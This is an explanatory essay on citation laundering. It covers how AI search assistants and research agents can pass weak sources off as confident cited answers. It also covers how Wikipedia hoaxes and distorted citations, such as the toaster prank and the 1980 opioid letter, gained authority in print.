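# Citation laundering through retrieval, and what it means for using AI to judge scientific and alignment claims

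## How a weak source becomes a confident answer

Citation laundering happens when a claim gains credibility because people cite and repeat it, though nobody has added evidence for it. The term comes from money laundering, in which each transfer puts more distance between the money and its origin. For example, a guess in a blog post turns up in a trade magazine and then in a review article, where readers see a journal's name beside it. Scholars complained about this long before chatbots existed, but it has become more pressing because people now put factual questions to AI systems that search the web and write answers with citations. These systems can complete the last few steps of this process in under a minute.

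Academics use the phrase "citation laundering" loosely. Some mean that an author hides self-citation by citing a colleague who cited the author's own work. Others mean that a writer cites several recent works that all took their information from one flawed source, and this is the sense that matters for judging whether a claim is true. A claim's root source is the first document to assert it, to which later mentions trace back.

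The 2019 study *Corporations’ use and misuse of evidence to influence health policy* gives a clear example of what it calls "source laundering". In a submission on taxing sugary drinks, the American Chamber of Commerce in South Africa claimed that Denmark had dropped its taxes on fat and sugar partly because shoppers were crossing the border. It cited a report co-written by the consultancy Oxford Economics. For Danish shopping habits, that report relied entirely on a factsheet from the Danish food industry's federation and a news story about a grocers' survey. Readers who checked the chamber's citation would find the consultancy's report, and would have to check that report's citations to trace the evidence to the industry.

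This can happen without anyone intending it. Anne-Wil Harzing's *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices* (2025) blames careless referencing for academics' belief in a click-bait claim about how many papers go uncited. The review *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, on a type of lung surgery, uses the researcher Greenberg's term for what such habits produce, "unfounded authority". The usual remedy is to go back to the original. The US Office of Research Integrity urges authors to take even the details of a reference from the original paper rather than from someone else's citation.

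*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) uses "citation laundering" in a narrower sense for AI tools, to mean that a model gives a wrong answer and credits it to a trusted source that contains no evidence for it. The older sense also includes a weak claim repeated through a chain of accurate citations.

### From a question to a cited answer

A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. On its own, it relies on patterns it absorbed in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model the text it finds before the model answers.

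A simple system uses the user's question as its search query; in others the model writes its own queries, often several. Software then ranks the documents. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, describe this step in a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Software converts each of about 670 expert-written articles into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the incoming question and picks the articles whose numbers are closest. This selects articles for their topic without checking whether they are true, which is harmless here because editors approved every article beforehand. In the service's other mode, the model searches the open web, where nobody has approved the pages in advance.

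Next the system copies text from the top results into the model's input, usually as excerpts if the documents are long. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) describes databases that cut documents into chunks and give each chunk an identifier that stays attached to it. The model then writes its answer from that input and marks which source each statement came from.

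Guo distinguishes two common designs for that last step. In one, the model generates citation markers as it writes the text. In the other, a second pass adds them to the finished draft. In both, the process that picks the citation is separate from the process that determines what the sentence claims, and neither design ensures that the citation points to the source that actually shaped the answer.

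A deep research agent, an AI system that plans, searches many times and writes a long cited report, goes through these steps repeatedly. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, put the number of searches at tens to hundreds per report. What the agent has already read determines what it looks for next, so one bad page can also misdirect later searches. The agent has to decide which sources to believe. According to Luo and colleagues, most existing systems have no separate mechanism for this and rely on the model's implicit sense of authority, consistency and timeliness.

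### An invented claim on its way through

Suppose that in 2019 an employee of a lamp company writes on the company's blog that eleven colleagues tried a bluish desk lamp for a week and made about 30% fewer typing errors. Two paragraphs later, the employee adds that there was no comparison group and that people may have got used to the typing test. A journalist at a trade newsletter writes this up as "Blue light cuts typing errors by 30%". A wellness site rewrites the newsletter's piece without the link, and nobody else investigates the claim.

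The result is a data void, a question on which so few people have published that a poor source can dominate the search results. Those results also won't show that evidence is missing, because people who have never tested something do not write pages saying so.

In 2026 an office manager asks an AI assistant whether blue light helps typists. The assistant searches for "blue light typing errors study". All three pages rank well, and the newsletter ranks first because its headline nearly repeats the query. The blog post, the only page with the caveats, ranks last of the three. A web search engine may give some weight to a site's reputation, but these three sites are too obscure to have much of one.

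The system then copies passages from the pages into the model's input. From the blog post, it takes the chunk with the 30% figure. It leaves out the next chunk, which contains the employee's doubts, because that chunk matched the query less well. It also leaves out the date at the top of the page and the banner advertising lamps. The input now holds three short passages that agree with one another, and nothing in them shows that the wellness site copied the newsletter and the newsletter copied the blog. The passages look like corroboration, although together they provide about as much evidence as one page.

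The model writes that research shows blue-enriched light reduces typing errors by around 30%, and cites the newsletter and the wellness site. Both links work, and both pages contain the claim. The office manager cannot see that the research involved eleven people at a lamp company seven years ago, or that the person who ran it had doubts about it. If the office manager repeats the figure on the firm's website, the next search could find it on a fourth page. The same loop occurred on Wikipedia before chatbots existed, and is known there as citogenesis.

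None of these losses is inevitable. An engineer can have the system pass along the date and publisher with every passage, and a good agent may open the blog post, read to the end and warn that the evidence is thin. One piece of evidence on how often this happens is discouraging. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers to questions about elections, and 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the finding. Still, the result leaves little doubt that the chatbots named their sources but almost never told readers what kind of sources they were.

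### Three ways for a citation to go wrong

People tend to call every bad AI citation a hallucination, which lumps together three faults with different causes and different cures.

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. A 2026 feature in *Nature* describes how Guillaume Cabanac of the University of Toulouse came across a citation to a paper of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a 2021 preprint he had never formally published. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the identifier that should lead to the paper, did not lead to the preprint.

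An unsupported citation cites a real work for a claim that is not in it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking the chatbot Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is real, but it is a qualitative study of poems that community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote about environmental change. It contains nothing about memory and no 27% figure.

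The remaining fault is a correct citation to a bad source, as in the office manager's answer about blue light. The cited work exists and says what the answer attributes to it, but the claim is still worthless. *From prohibition to integration*, a 2026 article on language models in scientific publishing, explains that references show where an idea came from but cannot establish whether it is right. Tay makes the same distinction by defining a "real" reference as one whose existence somebody can verify. A retracted paper is real by that standard, and so is one from a paper mill, a business that manufactures papers for sale.

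These problems need different checks. A database lookup exposes a fabricated reference in seconds. To catch an unsupported citation, a person or program must read the cited work and compare it with the sentence that cites it. The title of *From existence checking to semantic auditing* describes this shift from the first check to the second. Neither check detects a bad source. For that, somebody has to ask what the source's claim is based on, which in the lamp case means going back two pages and reading to the bottom.

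Fabricated references get most of the attention, and some of it is deserved. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call them a systemic threat to citation validity. Tay collects the counts in a 2026 article for the Singapore Management University library. Xu and colleagues found invalid or fabricated citations in about 1% of 56,381 papers from leading computing venues. In biomedicine, a screening of about 2.5 million open-access papers found at least one fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Tay attributes almost all of these to researchers who asked general chatbots for references without making them search.

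### What retrieval cures

A system that does search can make fabricated references very rare with a simple method that Tay describes. The system labels each record it retrieves, and the model writes its draft using only those labels, never a title or an author. An ordinary script then checks every label against the list of retrieved records, and if any label has no match, the model has to try again. Once all the labels match, the script replaces them with the full references from the database, so the model has no opportunity to make one up.

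Tay tested this on 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind. An automatic checker matched 93 of them, 14 with small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged 7 as suspicious. All 7 were real works with faulty catalogue entries. The probe was small and informal, as Tay says, but a study and a thesis from 2024 reached the same conclusion about earlier, similar tools.

Citations to the open web are harder to check because there is no closed list to compare them with. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though a few may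 have been real pages that the archive missed. All ten systems are old by late-2026 standards. The problem is also fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave a small link-checking tool to three models, one from the original ten and two newer, confirmed dead addresses fell below 1% of citations for all three.

Search can also lead a chatbot to present an old fabrication as real. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from articles dated before ChatGPT. The chatbot said the paper was real and gave as proof a web page from a journal that had cited it. A paid version spotted the fake with some prompts but not others.

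Retrieval helps less with bad sources than with fabricated references. Einarsson and colleagues think fabricated references are becoming less of a problem, but argue that grounding answers in documents "moves the problem rather than removing it", because a system that cites flawlessly still needs trustworthy sources. Their Icelandic experts reviewed 187 answers that the service had written from open web searches. In 65 of them (35%), they objected to at least one cited source, mostly as untrustworthy or irrelevant. When the service used the vetted articles instead, the experts objected far less often, and only because material was out of date. But those articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013, covered less, and the model often declined to answer.

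The 35% is not an error rate, because an expert can object to a source whose claim is true. It also may not apply to other topics, since the questions were about a heated referendum discussed in a language with about 370,000 speakers. In the experts' scores for the web answers, neither fluent writing nor relevance to the question predicted whether the sources were sound. Listing trusted sites in the model's instructions helped only a little, raising those sites' share of the citations from 12% to 21%.

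### What a model remembers and what it looks up

A claim can reach a model's answer through training or through retrieval. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts an enormous body of text well. The model retains much of what the text contained, but no record of which document each piece of information came from. Retrieved text stays in the model's input for one conversation and does not change those numbers.

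Through retrieval, a page published this morning can be in an answer by this afternoon, while training won't pick it up until the developer trains again. Retrieval also picks up corrections sooner. If the lamp company deletes its blog post, searches stop finding it, but a model that learned the claim in training still has it.

Early chatbots cited from memory alone, which Tay compares to asking a person for references without letting them look anything up. Modern systems mix memory and search, often within a sentence, and a reader cannot tell which one produced a given statement. Even a statement with a citation beside it may have come from memory. The dead links that Rao and colleagues collected give a rare glimpse of this. For some systems, many of the dead addresses had once been real pages, which is what a search of a slightly outdated index would return. For four OpenAI models, none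 of the dead addresses had any trace in the archive. Rao and colleagues read that as consistent with addresses that did not come from search results, though they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

A model's memory can also protect it from a bad page, because a model trained on plenty of sound material about a subject can compare the page with what it learned. It lacks this protection on subjects that hardly anyone has written about.

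### Asking an assistant whether a claim holds

An AI research assistant is an AI system that people use to find, summarise or judge research. Labenbacher et al. (2026) describe such tools entering research workflows in the health sciences, where early evaluations suggest that they speed up literature reviews. Asking these tools to judge a claim is more consequential than asking them to find papers. A peer reviewer might ask whether other laboratories have reproduced a result that a manuscript relies on, and an official drafting guidance might ask whether a treatment works. An evaluator might ask about an alignment claim, which is a claim about whether an AI system has the aims its developers intend, or whether a method gives it those aims. For example, the evaluator might ask whether a published method really detects deception in language models. Only one or two groups may have published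 anything on a question that new.

In each case the person asks because they do not already know, so a bad answer is hard to catch. Illingworth noticed the invented 27% only as an author of the paper, and admits that a summary of anyone else's paper would have given no sign of the error. People may also trust the verdict more than the assistant deserves. Public bodies have begun answering citizens with these systems, and Einarsson and colleagues point out that people who use such a service rely on the institution to vouch for both the facts and the sources.

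Long reports make checking harder still. Luo and colleagues note that users, other AI agents and decision processes treat these reports directly as conclusions, and that one polluted finding can appear among dozens of correct citations. If a report has forty citations and one points to a bad source, a reader who checks five at random will miss it seven times out of eight.

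## False claims that passed through Wikipedia into print

Wikipedia has the best-documented cases of a false claim later being used as evidence for itself. Almost anyone can edit it, but editors are supposed to cite published sources, and this rule keeps out a lot of nonsense. A newspaper article usually counts as a published source, though, even if the journalist took the information from Wikipedia, and few editors can tell when that has happened.

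Randall Munroe's xkcd webcomic *Citogenesis* (2011) gave this loop its name. In its made-up example, someone adds to Wikipedia, without a source, that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project. A writer in a hurry looks Chu up and repeats the claim in a news story. Surprised readers flag the claim on Wikipedia, but a passing editor searches the web, finds the news story and adds it as a citation. Slightly more careful writers then repeat the claim because it has a source, and each of their articles can become another citation.

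In the comic, the claim gets its footnote because somebody doubted it, and the footnote then protects it. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, explains that editors often delete or tag a statement that has no reference, but those who don't know the subject are extremely unlikely to check a newly added reference.

### The inventor of the toaster

On 6 February 2012, a British university lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia and mentioned that a friend had entered his own name there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex replaced the friend's name with that of the student in the next seat, Alan MacMasters. The article then credited MacMasters with inventing the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

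The BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a 2022 investigation by Marco Silva, describes how the joke spread. The *Daily Mirror* soon listed MacMasters's toaster among Britain's life-changing inventions. In February 2013 Alex wrote a separate article about the inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself doctored to look Victorian. Over the years, more than a dozen books and the Scottish government's Brand Scotland website repeated the story. A Scottish primary school held a day of activities in the inventor's memory. In 2018 the Bank of England included MacMasters among 989 apparently eligible scientists for the new £50 note, and dropped the name only after extra checks.

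The biography grew to include invented details, such as work on lighting for the London Underground, and Alex waited for the media to repeat them so that the coverage could serve as a source. "I would cite them, and they would become fact," Alex told the BBC.

The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a teacher in Kent mentioned MacMasters in class. A 15-year-old pupil named Adam did not doubt that the inventor existed, but he thought the photograph looked edited and posted about it on Reddit. The post reached a forum of Wikipedia's critics and then Wikipedia's editors, who nominated the article for deletion in less than a day. Many of the references would have passed an ordinary check, because they led to real publications that credited MacMasters. Unlike the copyists, Silva consulted museum curators and toaster collectors. They pointed to Frank Shailor of General Electric, who filed the first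 patent for a commercially successful toaster in 1909.

### The inventor of the cardboard box

The evidence about the cardboard box is less complete. According to Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents*, someone who edited for a single day in 2007 wrote that Sir Malcolm Augustus Thornhill made the first cardboard box. The claim was removed a year later, but other accounts kept restoring it. By 2009 it had appeared in at least two books, and in 2016 someone cited one of them in the Wikipedia article.

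Nobody appears to have confessed to inventing Thornhill, and in March 2022 the list's entry on the case carried a "citation needed" tag. An obscure Thornhill may have made boxes, but the claim has spread widely on little evidence. Country Life's *Curious Questions* credits Sir Malcolm Thornhill with making cardboard boxes in 1817. Gizmodo notes that some people name Thornhill but that there is scant evidence of who he was. It dates the first documented cardboard box, which held a German board game, to the same year. If Thornhill was invented, the matching date would have made the claim more plausible.

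### How fast the loop closes, and how hard it is to undo

Some of these loops take very little time. *Citogenesis*, a page from explain xkcd, a guide to the comic written by its readers, describes how an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the many first names in the German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg's Wikipedia article on the evening before he was presented as economics minister on 10 February 2009. Many major German newspapers printed the wrong name the next day, and Wikipedia's editors then cited those newspapers to argue for keeping it.

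A false claim can be hard to remove from Wikipedia, even for the person who added it. In February 2009, the journalist Andreas Kopietz anonymously added a joke to German Wikipedia, claiming that Berliners called the tiled boulevard Karl-Marx-Allee "Stalin's bathroom". Several publications repeated the claim. When Kopietz tried to remove it, other editors correctly followed the rules and restored it, because it now had reliable citations.

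False claims that spread from Wikipedia have harmed people. For more than six years, Wikipedia named Joe Streater as a key culprit in a basketball-fixing scandal at Boston College in the 1978–79 season. Streater was innocent and had not played for the team that season. The writer Ben Koo was puzzled by how many websites mentioned Streater until he realised that all of the accounts went back to Wikipedia.

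False claims from Wikipedia have also appeared in research journals. Health economists compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year of life for less if the person is in poor health. A 2011 article in a Serbian medical journal credited two experts, Christopher Cundell and Carlos McCartney, with inventing the measure in 1956. Wikipedia had named the pair long before, along with a third inventor, Toni Morgan, whose name is an anagram of "giant moron". The journal's reviewers evidently missed the error, perhaps because reviewers read introductions less closely than results. Somebody then cited the article on Wikipedia as the source for the claim.

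In 2019 the physician James Heilman found that DrugBank, an online database about medicines, had copied a large amount of text from Wikipedia's articles on drugs, while many of those articles cited DrugBank. This made many more such loops possible. The copied text was not necessarily false, but someone who found that DrugBank and Wikipedia agreed could have been comparing Wikipedia with itself.

In March 2022 Wikipedia's list held 43 incidents, which show that loops occur but not how often. Annie Rauwerda, who patrols Wikipedia for vandalism, argues in Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* that their prevalence is practically impossible to know because they are so hard to detect. The list probably also contains too many jokes, because pranksters confess and joke names attract attention, while nobody comes forward about an honest mistake. Few wrong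 dates have enthusiasts looking out for them, as the launch year of one Casio watch did. Wikipedia had it wrong for ten years, and the BBC, the *Guardian* and Bloomberg all repeated the error before watch enthusiasts got it corrected.

### Counting citations to Wikipedia

Case lists start from known falsehoods, whereas *References that anyone can edit* (Bould, Hladkowicz and colleagues, 2014) counted citations to Wikipedia in health research, whether or not the content was true. The team searched two large citation databases in February 2012 for references that mentioned Wikipedia, and kept English-language articles from journals listed in the main medical indexes. They found 2,049 citations to Wikipedia in 1,433 articles from 1,008 journals. The yearly number had risen since 2004, except between 2009 and 2010, and most of the citations came after December 2010. The journals included prestigious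 ones such as *Nature*, *Science* and the *BMJ*, which published the study.

The researchers also sorted the citations by purpose. Over half supported a definition or description, which is fairly harmless. In 97 cases (4.8%), however, the author cited Wikipedia instead of an original study. One article cited Wikipedia for the statement that vitamin D supplements might help treat and prevent some cancers, although the Wikipedia page listed the original sources.

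Bould and colleagues stress that such papers are a small minority of the health literature and that they found no evidence of harm. Their counts are raw totals, so some of the growth may reflect the growing number of papers. A bigger limitation is that they could count only papers that openly cited Wikipedia, which do the least damage because a reader who sees "Wikipedia" in a reference list knows to be careful.

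Most researchers who use Wikipedia probably don't admit it. Universities tell people not to cite it, and by one count only 0.01% of scientific articles cite it directly. *Wikipedia Citations* (2024), which describes a tool for extracting references from the encyclopedia, also notes that Wikipedia clearly influences research but research papers seldom acknowledge it. Measuring this hidden use required looking for it in the papers' wording.

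### A randomised trial

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran an experiment to test whether Wikipedia influences scientific papers. They paid PhD students $100 an article to write 43 entries on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and held back the rest as a control group. Then they checked whether later chemistry papers resembled the uploaded entries more than the withheld ones.

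To measure resemblance, they turned each text into a long list of word counts, with extra weight for rare words. If v₁ and v₂ are the lists for a Wikipedia entry and a research paper, their similarity is

(v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results, and the denominator adjusts for the lengths of the lists. The score is 0% if the texts share no words and 100% if they use the same words in the same proportions. An average pair scored about 1.5%, because most chemistry papers have little to do with any one topic.

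Thompson and Hanley compared papers from 50 leading journals in the six months before the upload with papers published three to nine months after it. Average similarity between the hidden entries and the papers fell by 0.026 percentage points, because chemists had moved on to other subjects. The change for the uploaded entries was 0.033 points higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two groups differed only in whether they were uploaded, so this is good evidence that Wikipedia changed what chemists wrote.

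The effect is about 2% of the average similarity score. Thompson and Hanley roughly estimate that each Wikipedia entry influenced about 250 papers "to some extent". Their estimate assumes that the effect falls on the 4% of papers most similar to the entry, and scales up from 41 papers at one publisher, Elsevier, to the whole market. The influence on each paper may be a few words, and the method cannot identify any particular paper as influenced. The causal result rests on 43 chemistry entries, because the trial's second wave, 45 entries on econometrics, attracted too few readers for an effect to be detectable.

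The effect was largest in the papers' introductions and less than half that size in their methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia more to describe their field than to design their experiments, though many would have chosen their methods before the entries went online. The QALY story also got into print through introductions, where a background claim can pass from one paper to the next without anyone testing it.

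Thompson and Hanley also tracked citations to the research papers that the entries referenced. By their main estimate, papers listed in the uploaded entries received 91% more citations than papers listed in the hidden ones. This estimate is uncertain, because another of their statistical models, run on the same data, gave a much smaller difference that could be chance. If the increase is real, researchers may have found the papers through Wikipedia and read them, or they may have read only the Wikipedia entry and copied its references. A reader couldn't tell from the reference list whether an author who cited a primary study had read it or knew it only from Wikipedia.

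The trial did not measure how well falsehoods spread, because its entries came from students with expertise in the subject. A chemist might well notice a wrong reaction but has no professional reason to question a claim about who invented the toaster. The researchers treat the influence as good news. Zastrow (2017) reported for *Nature* that Thompson thinks Wikipedia at its best could serve as a constantly updated, free review of research.

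### What a bad edit leaves behind

Wikipedia's defenders have a good case on accuracy. A 2005 comparison found about four inaccuracies in an average Wikipedia science article and three in its *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counterpart. *Research Citations Building Trust in Wikipedia* (2024) cites a 2020 study by Nicholson and colleagues, who found that research cited on Wikipedia was more than twice as likely to be supported as the scientific literature in general. But that finding doesn't show whether Wikipedia describes the research correctly, and it doesn't rule out citations to individual bad papers, including retracted ones.

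Their better argument is that Wikipedia's mistakes leave evidence. The site keeps every past version of an article, with the time of each edit and the username or internet address of whoever made it. To prove a loop, an investigator has to show that the unsourced edit came before every publication that now supports it, and the edit history gives the date of that edit. It can also settle disputes about the hoaxes themselves. Rauwerda dates the toaster prank to 2011 and the BBC to 2012, and anyone can check the toaster article's history to see who is right.

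Wikipedia's edit histories are public, but that doesn't ensure anyone checks them. The history of the MacMasters article was public for nine years before a schoolboy questioned the photograph. Research papers that cite Wikipedia often omit the date and time of access, so a reader can't tell which version the author saw. Correcting a Wikipedia article also leaves the error in books already in print.

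Even so, public pages give strangers a chance to catch errors, including AI errors. *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (Polygnotus, 2026) describes what happens when people use chatbots to write Wikipedia articles. The models have learned that proper articles contain PubMed numbers, which identify medical papers, but not what the numbers are for. As a result, the article on a fish cited a 1975 paper about lorazepam and sexual disorders, and the list of Chicago's tallest buildings cited research on photosynthesis. A volunteer could find these citations because they were on public pages, whereas only one person has the chance to notice if a chatbot gives the same wrong number in a private conversation.

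A chatbot's cited answer usually leaves much less of a record than a Wikipedia edit. The user can save the text and the links, but a linked page may have changed since the system retrieved it. The user often cannot see which passages the system copied into the model's input, or which pages it retrieved but did not cite. The developer may keep logs, but outsiders cannot search them. If a claim came from the model's training, there is no document to trace. Some of this is a design choice, since systems that label each retrieved record, like the ones Tay describes, could show users exactly what the model received.

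The missing dates are a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot makes up a name for the stapler's inventor, and a blogger publishes it without mentioning the chatbot. Other chatbots then find the blog, or an AI-written encyclopedia that copied it, and cite it. An investigator who traces the claim back to the blog post will probably take it for the original source, because the chatbot conversation was private and left no public record. Loops that run through chatbots could therefore be common even if few are documented.

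The nearest equivalent to Wikipedia's list is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, including deepfake scams and data leaks. But the database depends on people noticing failures and reporting them. One entry concerns "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsensical phrase that turned up in scientific papers. Researchers reportedly traced it to contaminated AI training data. They could follow it from paper to paper because no microscopist would write it. A wrong date or an inflated percentage is much harder to trace because people also make those errors without AI.

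## Preprints, predatory journals and retracted papers that stay in circulation

Scientific journals have stronger defences against copied errors than Wikipedia does. In peer review, a journal's editor normally sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who look for faults and advise whether to publish it. If someone later uncovers a serious error or fraud, the journal can retract the paper by publishing a notice that withdraws it. The retracted paper usually stays online with a warning attached, because other work may already depend on it.

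Authors can also publish without passing these checks. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server, such as arXiv for physics and computing, before or instead of submitting it to a journal. Moderators do a rough check that a submission belongs on the server, but they don't review it, so an experimenter was able to post papers about an invented eye disease to test whether chatbots would treat it as real. A predatory journal charges authors a fee and publishes their papers with little or no review, even if its website promises otherwise.

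Two of the best-documented cases of a claim gaining unearned authority took place largely in respectable medical journals, so readers cannot protect themselves from bad claims just by avoiding preprints and predatory journals.

### How a belief about a muscle disease gained authority

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. By the 2000s many researchers accepted that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined how they had come to believe this. Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, collected the English-language papers in PubMed that made statements about the claim and mapped which earlier papers each statement cited. The map contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

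Greenberg compared ten papers that reported relevant measurements. Four supported the claim, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

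The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, and the six critical ones received 6%. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Although nobody had refuted the critical results, other authors left them out, and so did some of the people who had produced them. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also published a paper with evidence that immune cells invading the muscle made the protein, in this disease and in similar ones. Its researchers never cited that paper, though they cited other measurements on the subject 104 times.

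Greenberg's second distortion is amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, usually reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, the chains a reader could follow from one paper to the next. A new paper that cites a review with n outgoing paths adds n + 1 paths, so paths can grow far faster than citations. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by a single research group. The critical view ended the period with 21 citations and 28 paths. Much of that contrast comes from the way paths multiply, so the 94% figure is a fairer measure of how lopsided the citing was.

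Greenberg groups the remaining distortions as invention, because in each of them the citation creates support that did not exist before:

- Citation diversion means citing a paper for something other than what it found. One study had detected neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and had found the precursor or the protein in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as supporting the claim, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 paths.
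- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact. One team suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited that team for the flat statement that the deposits come first.
- A dead end citation leads to a paper that doesn't discuss the matter at all. Of 37 citations for the idea that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears, nine were of this kind.
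- Back door invention presents a conference abstract as if it were a full, peer-reviewed paper. Seven papers did this, in 17 citations.
- Title invention announces an experimental result in a paper's title when the paper reports no such experiment.

These habits also helped researchers get funding. Greenberg obtained nine research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight. One proposal justified its plan by stating as fact that the build-up happens early, and cited two papers. The first had offered this only as a hypothesis, and the second, which cited the first, had called it likely.

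Greenberg did no experiments, so he could not show that the claim was false. But his study shows that the field's confidence in it depended on what authors omitted. When he simulated every author who cited supportive evidence also citing the available critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the famous ones. Classifying statements as supportive or critical takes judgement, but a second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including every one with primary data.

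Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. The review *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of lung surgery that mostly cited one another, while an article that questioned whether the surgery worked got two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traces claims about irrigation, food and water through thousands of documents and counts the citation chains that end in a document that gives no source or never made the claim. People build citation maps when they already suspect a problem, so we can't use the maps to estimate what share of scientific beliefs would fail the same test.

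### Five sentences about addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. They gave no details of their methods. Jick later said that they had not followed the patients after they left hospital, so the letter contained no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months.

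*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations to Porter and Jick's letter by March 2017. Eleven other letters from the journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed Porter and Jick's letter. They found that 439 of the articles (72.2%) used the letter to argue that people who take opioids rarely become addicted, and that 491 (80.8%) left out the fact that its patients were in hospital.

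In Greenberg's terms, the chief distortion here is citation diversion, because authors applied a finding about hospital wards to long-term pain. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* quotes a 1998 article which stated that pain patients with no history of drug abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Amplification followed, because each paper that repeated the claim without new data became another source to cite. There was also something close to back door invention when *Scientific American* called the letter an "extensive study" in 1990 and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001. Transmutation does not fit, because Porter and Jick had stated a conclusion rather than a guess. Leung and colleagues did not check whether the citing authors ignored contrary evidence, so their count can't establish citation bias.

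Many of these authors may never have seen the letter, which takes about a minute to read. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, checking it meant finding a printed copy of the issue.

Some of the people spreading this claim had a product to sell, unlike the muscle-disease researchers. Citations of the 1980 letter increased noticeably after Purdue Pharma introduced the opioid OxyContin in 1995. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues, 2024) found 3,666 documents that mentioned one or more of 15 papers, including the letter, in an archive of documents that opioid companies had disclosed in lawsuits. Purdue had given its sales force a template for answering doctors who worried about addiction. The template cited the letter but misstated how long the patients had taken opioids. An application to the US drug regulator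 for another opioid, Roxicodone, listed the letter as a reference but didn't discuss it.

Another of the 15 papers, a 1989 report on a single patient, introduced the term "pseudoaddiction" for the idea that a patient who seems addicted may simply need more pain relief. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found the term in 224 articles by 2014. Only 18 contributed to the idea or questioned it, and none tested it empirically. Even so, a network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised ruling out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a drug problem. Gupta and colleagues note that the network may not have known how little evidence there was.

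Leung and colleagues believe that misuse of the letter contributed to North America's opioid crisis. That is plausible, but citation counts can't separate the letter's influence from that of marketing that promoted the same message. In 2017, 37 years after the letter appeared, the journal attached an editor's note to it, CBS News reported. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker called the step unprecedented.

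### Journals that print almost anything

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Citation Contamination* (2019) mentions a predatory journal that appointed a "Dr. Szust" to its editorial board. Szust is an invented academic whose name plays on a Polish word for a fraud. The journal still listed Szust after the hoax became widely known.

Articles in predatory journals are worse on average. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* (2025) cites a study of predatory biomedical journals in which few articles reported basics such as ethics approval, funding or how researchers had assigned patients to treatments. Individual articles may still be right. The journals deceive some honest authors, and Laine, Babski and colleagues (2025) count authors among the victims in *Predatory journals*, a joint statement by medical editors.

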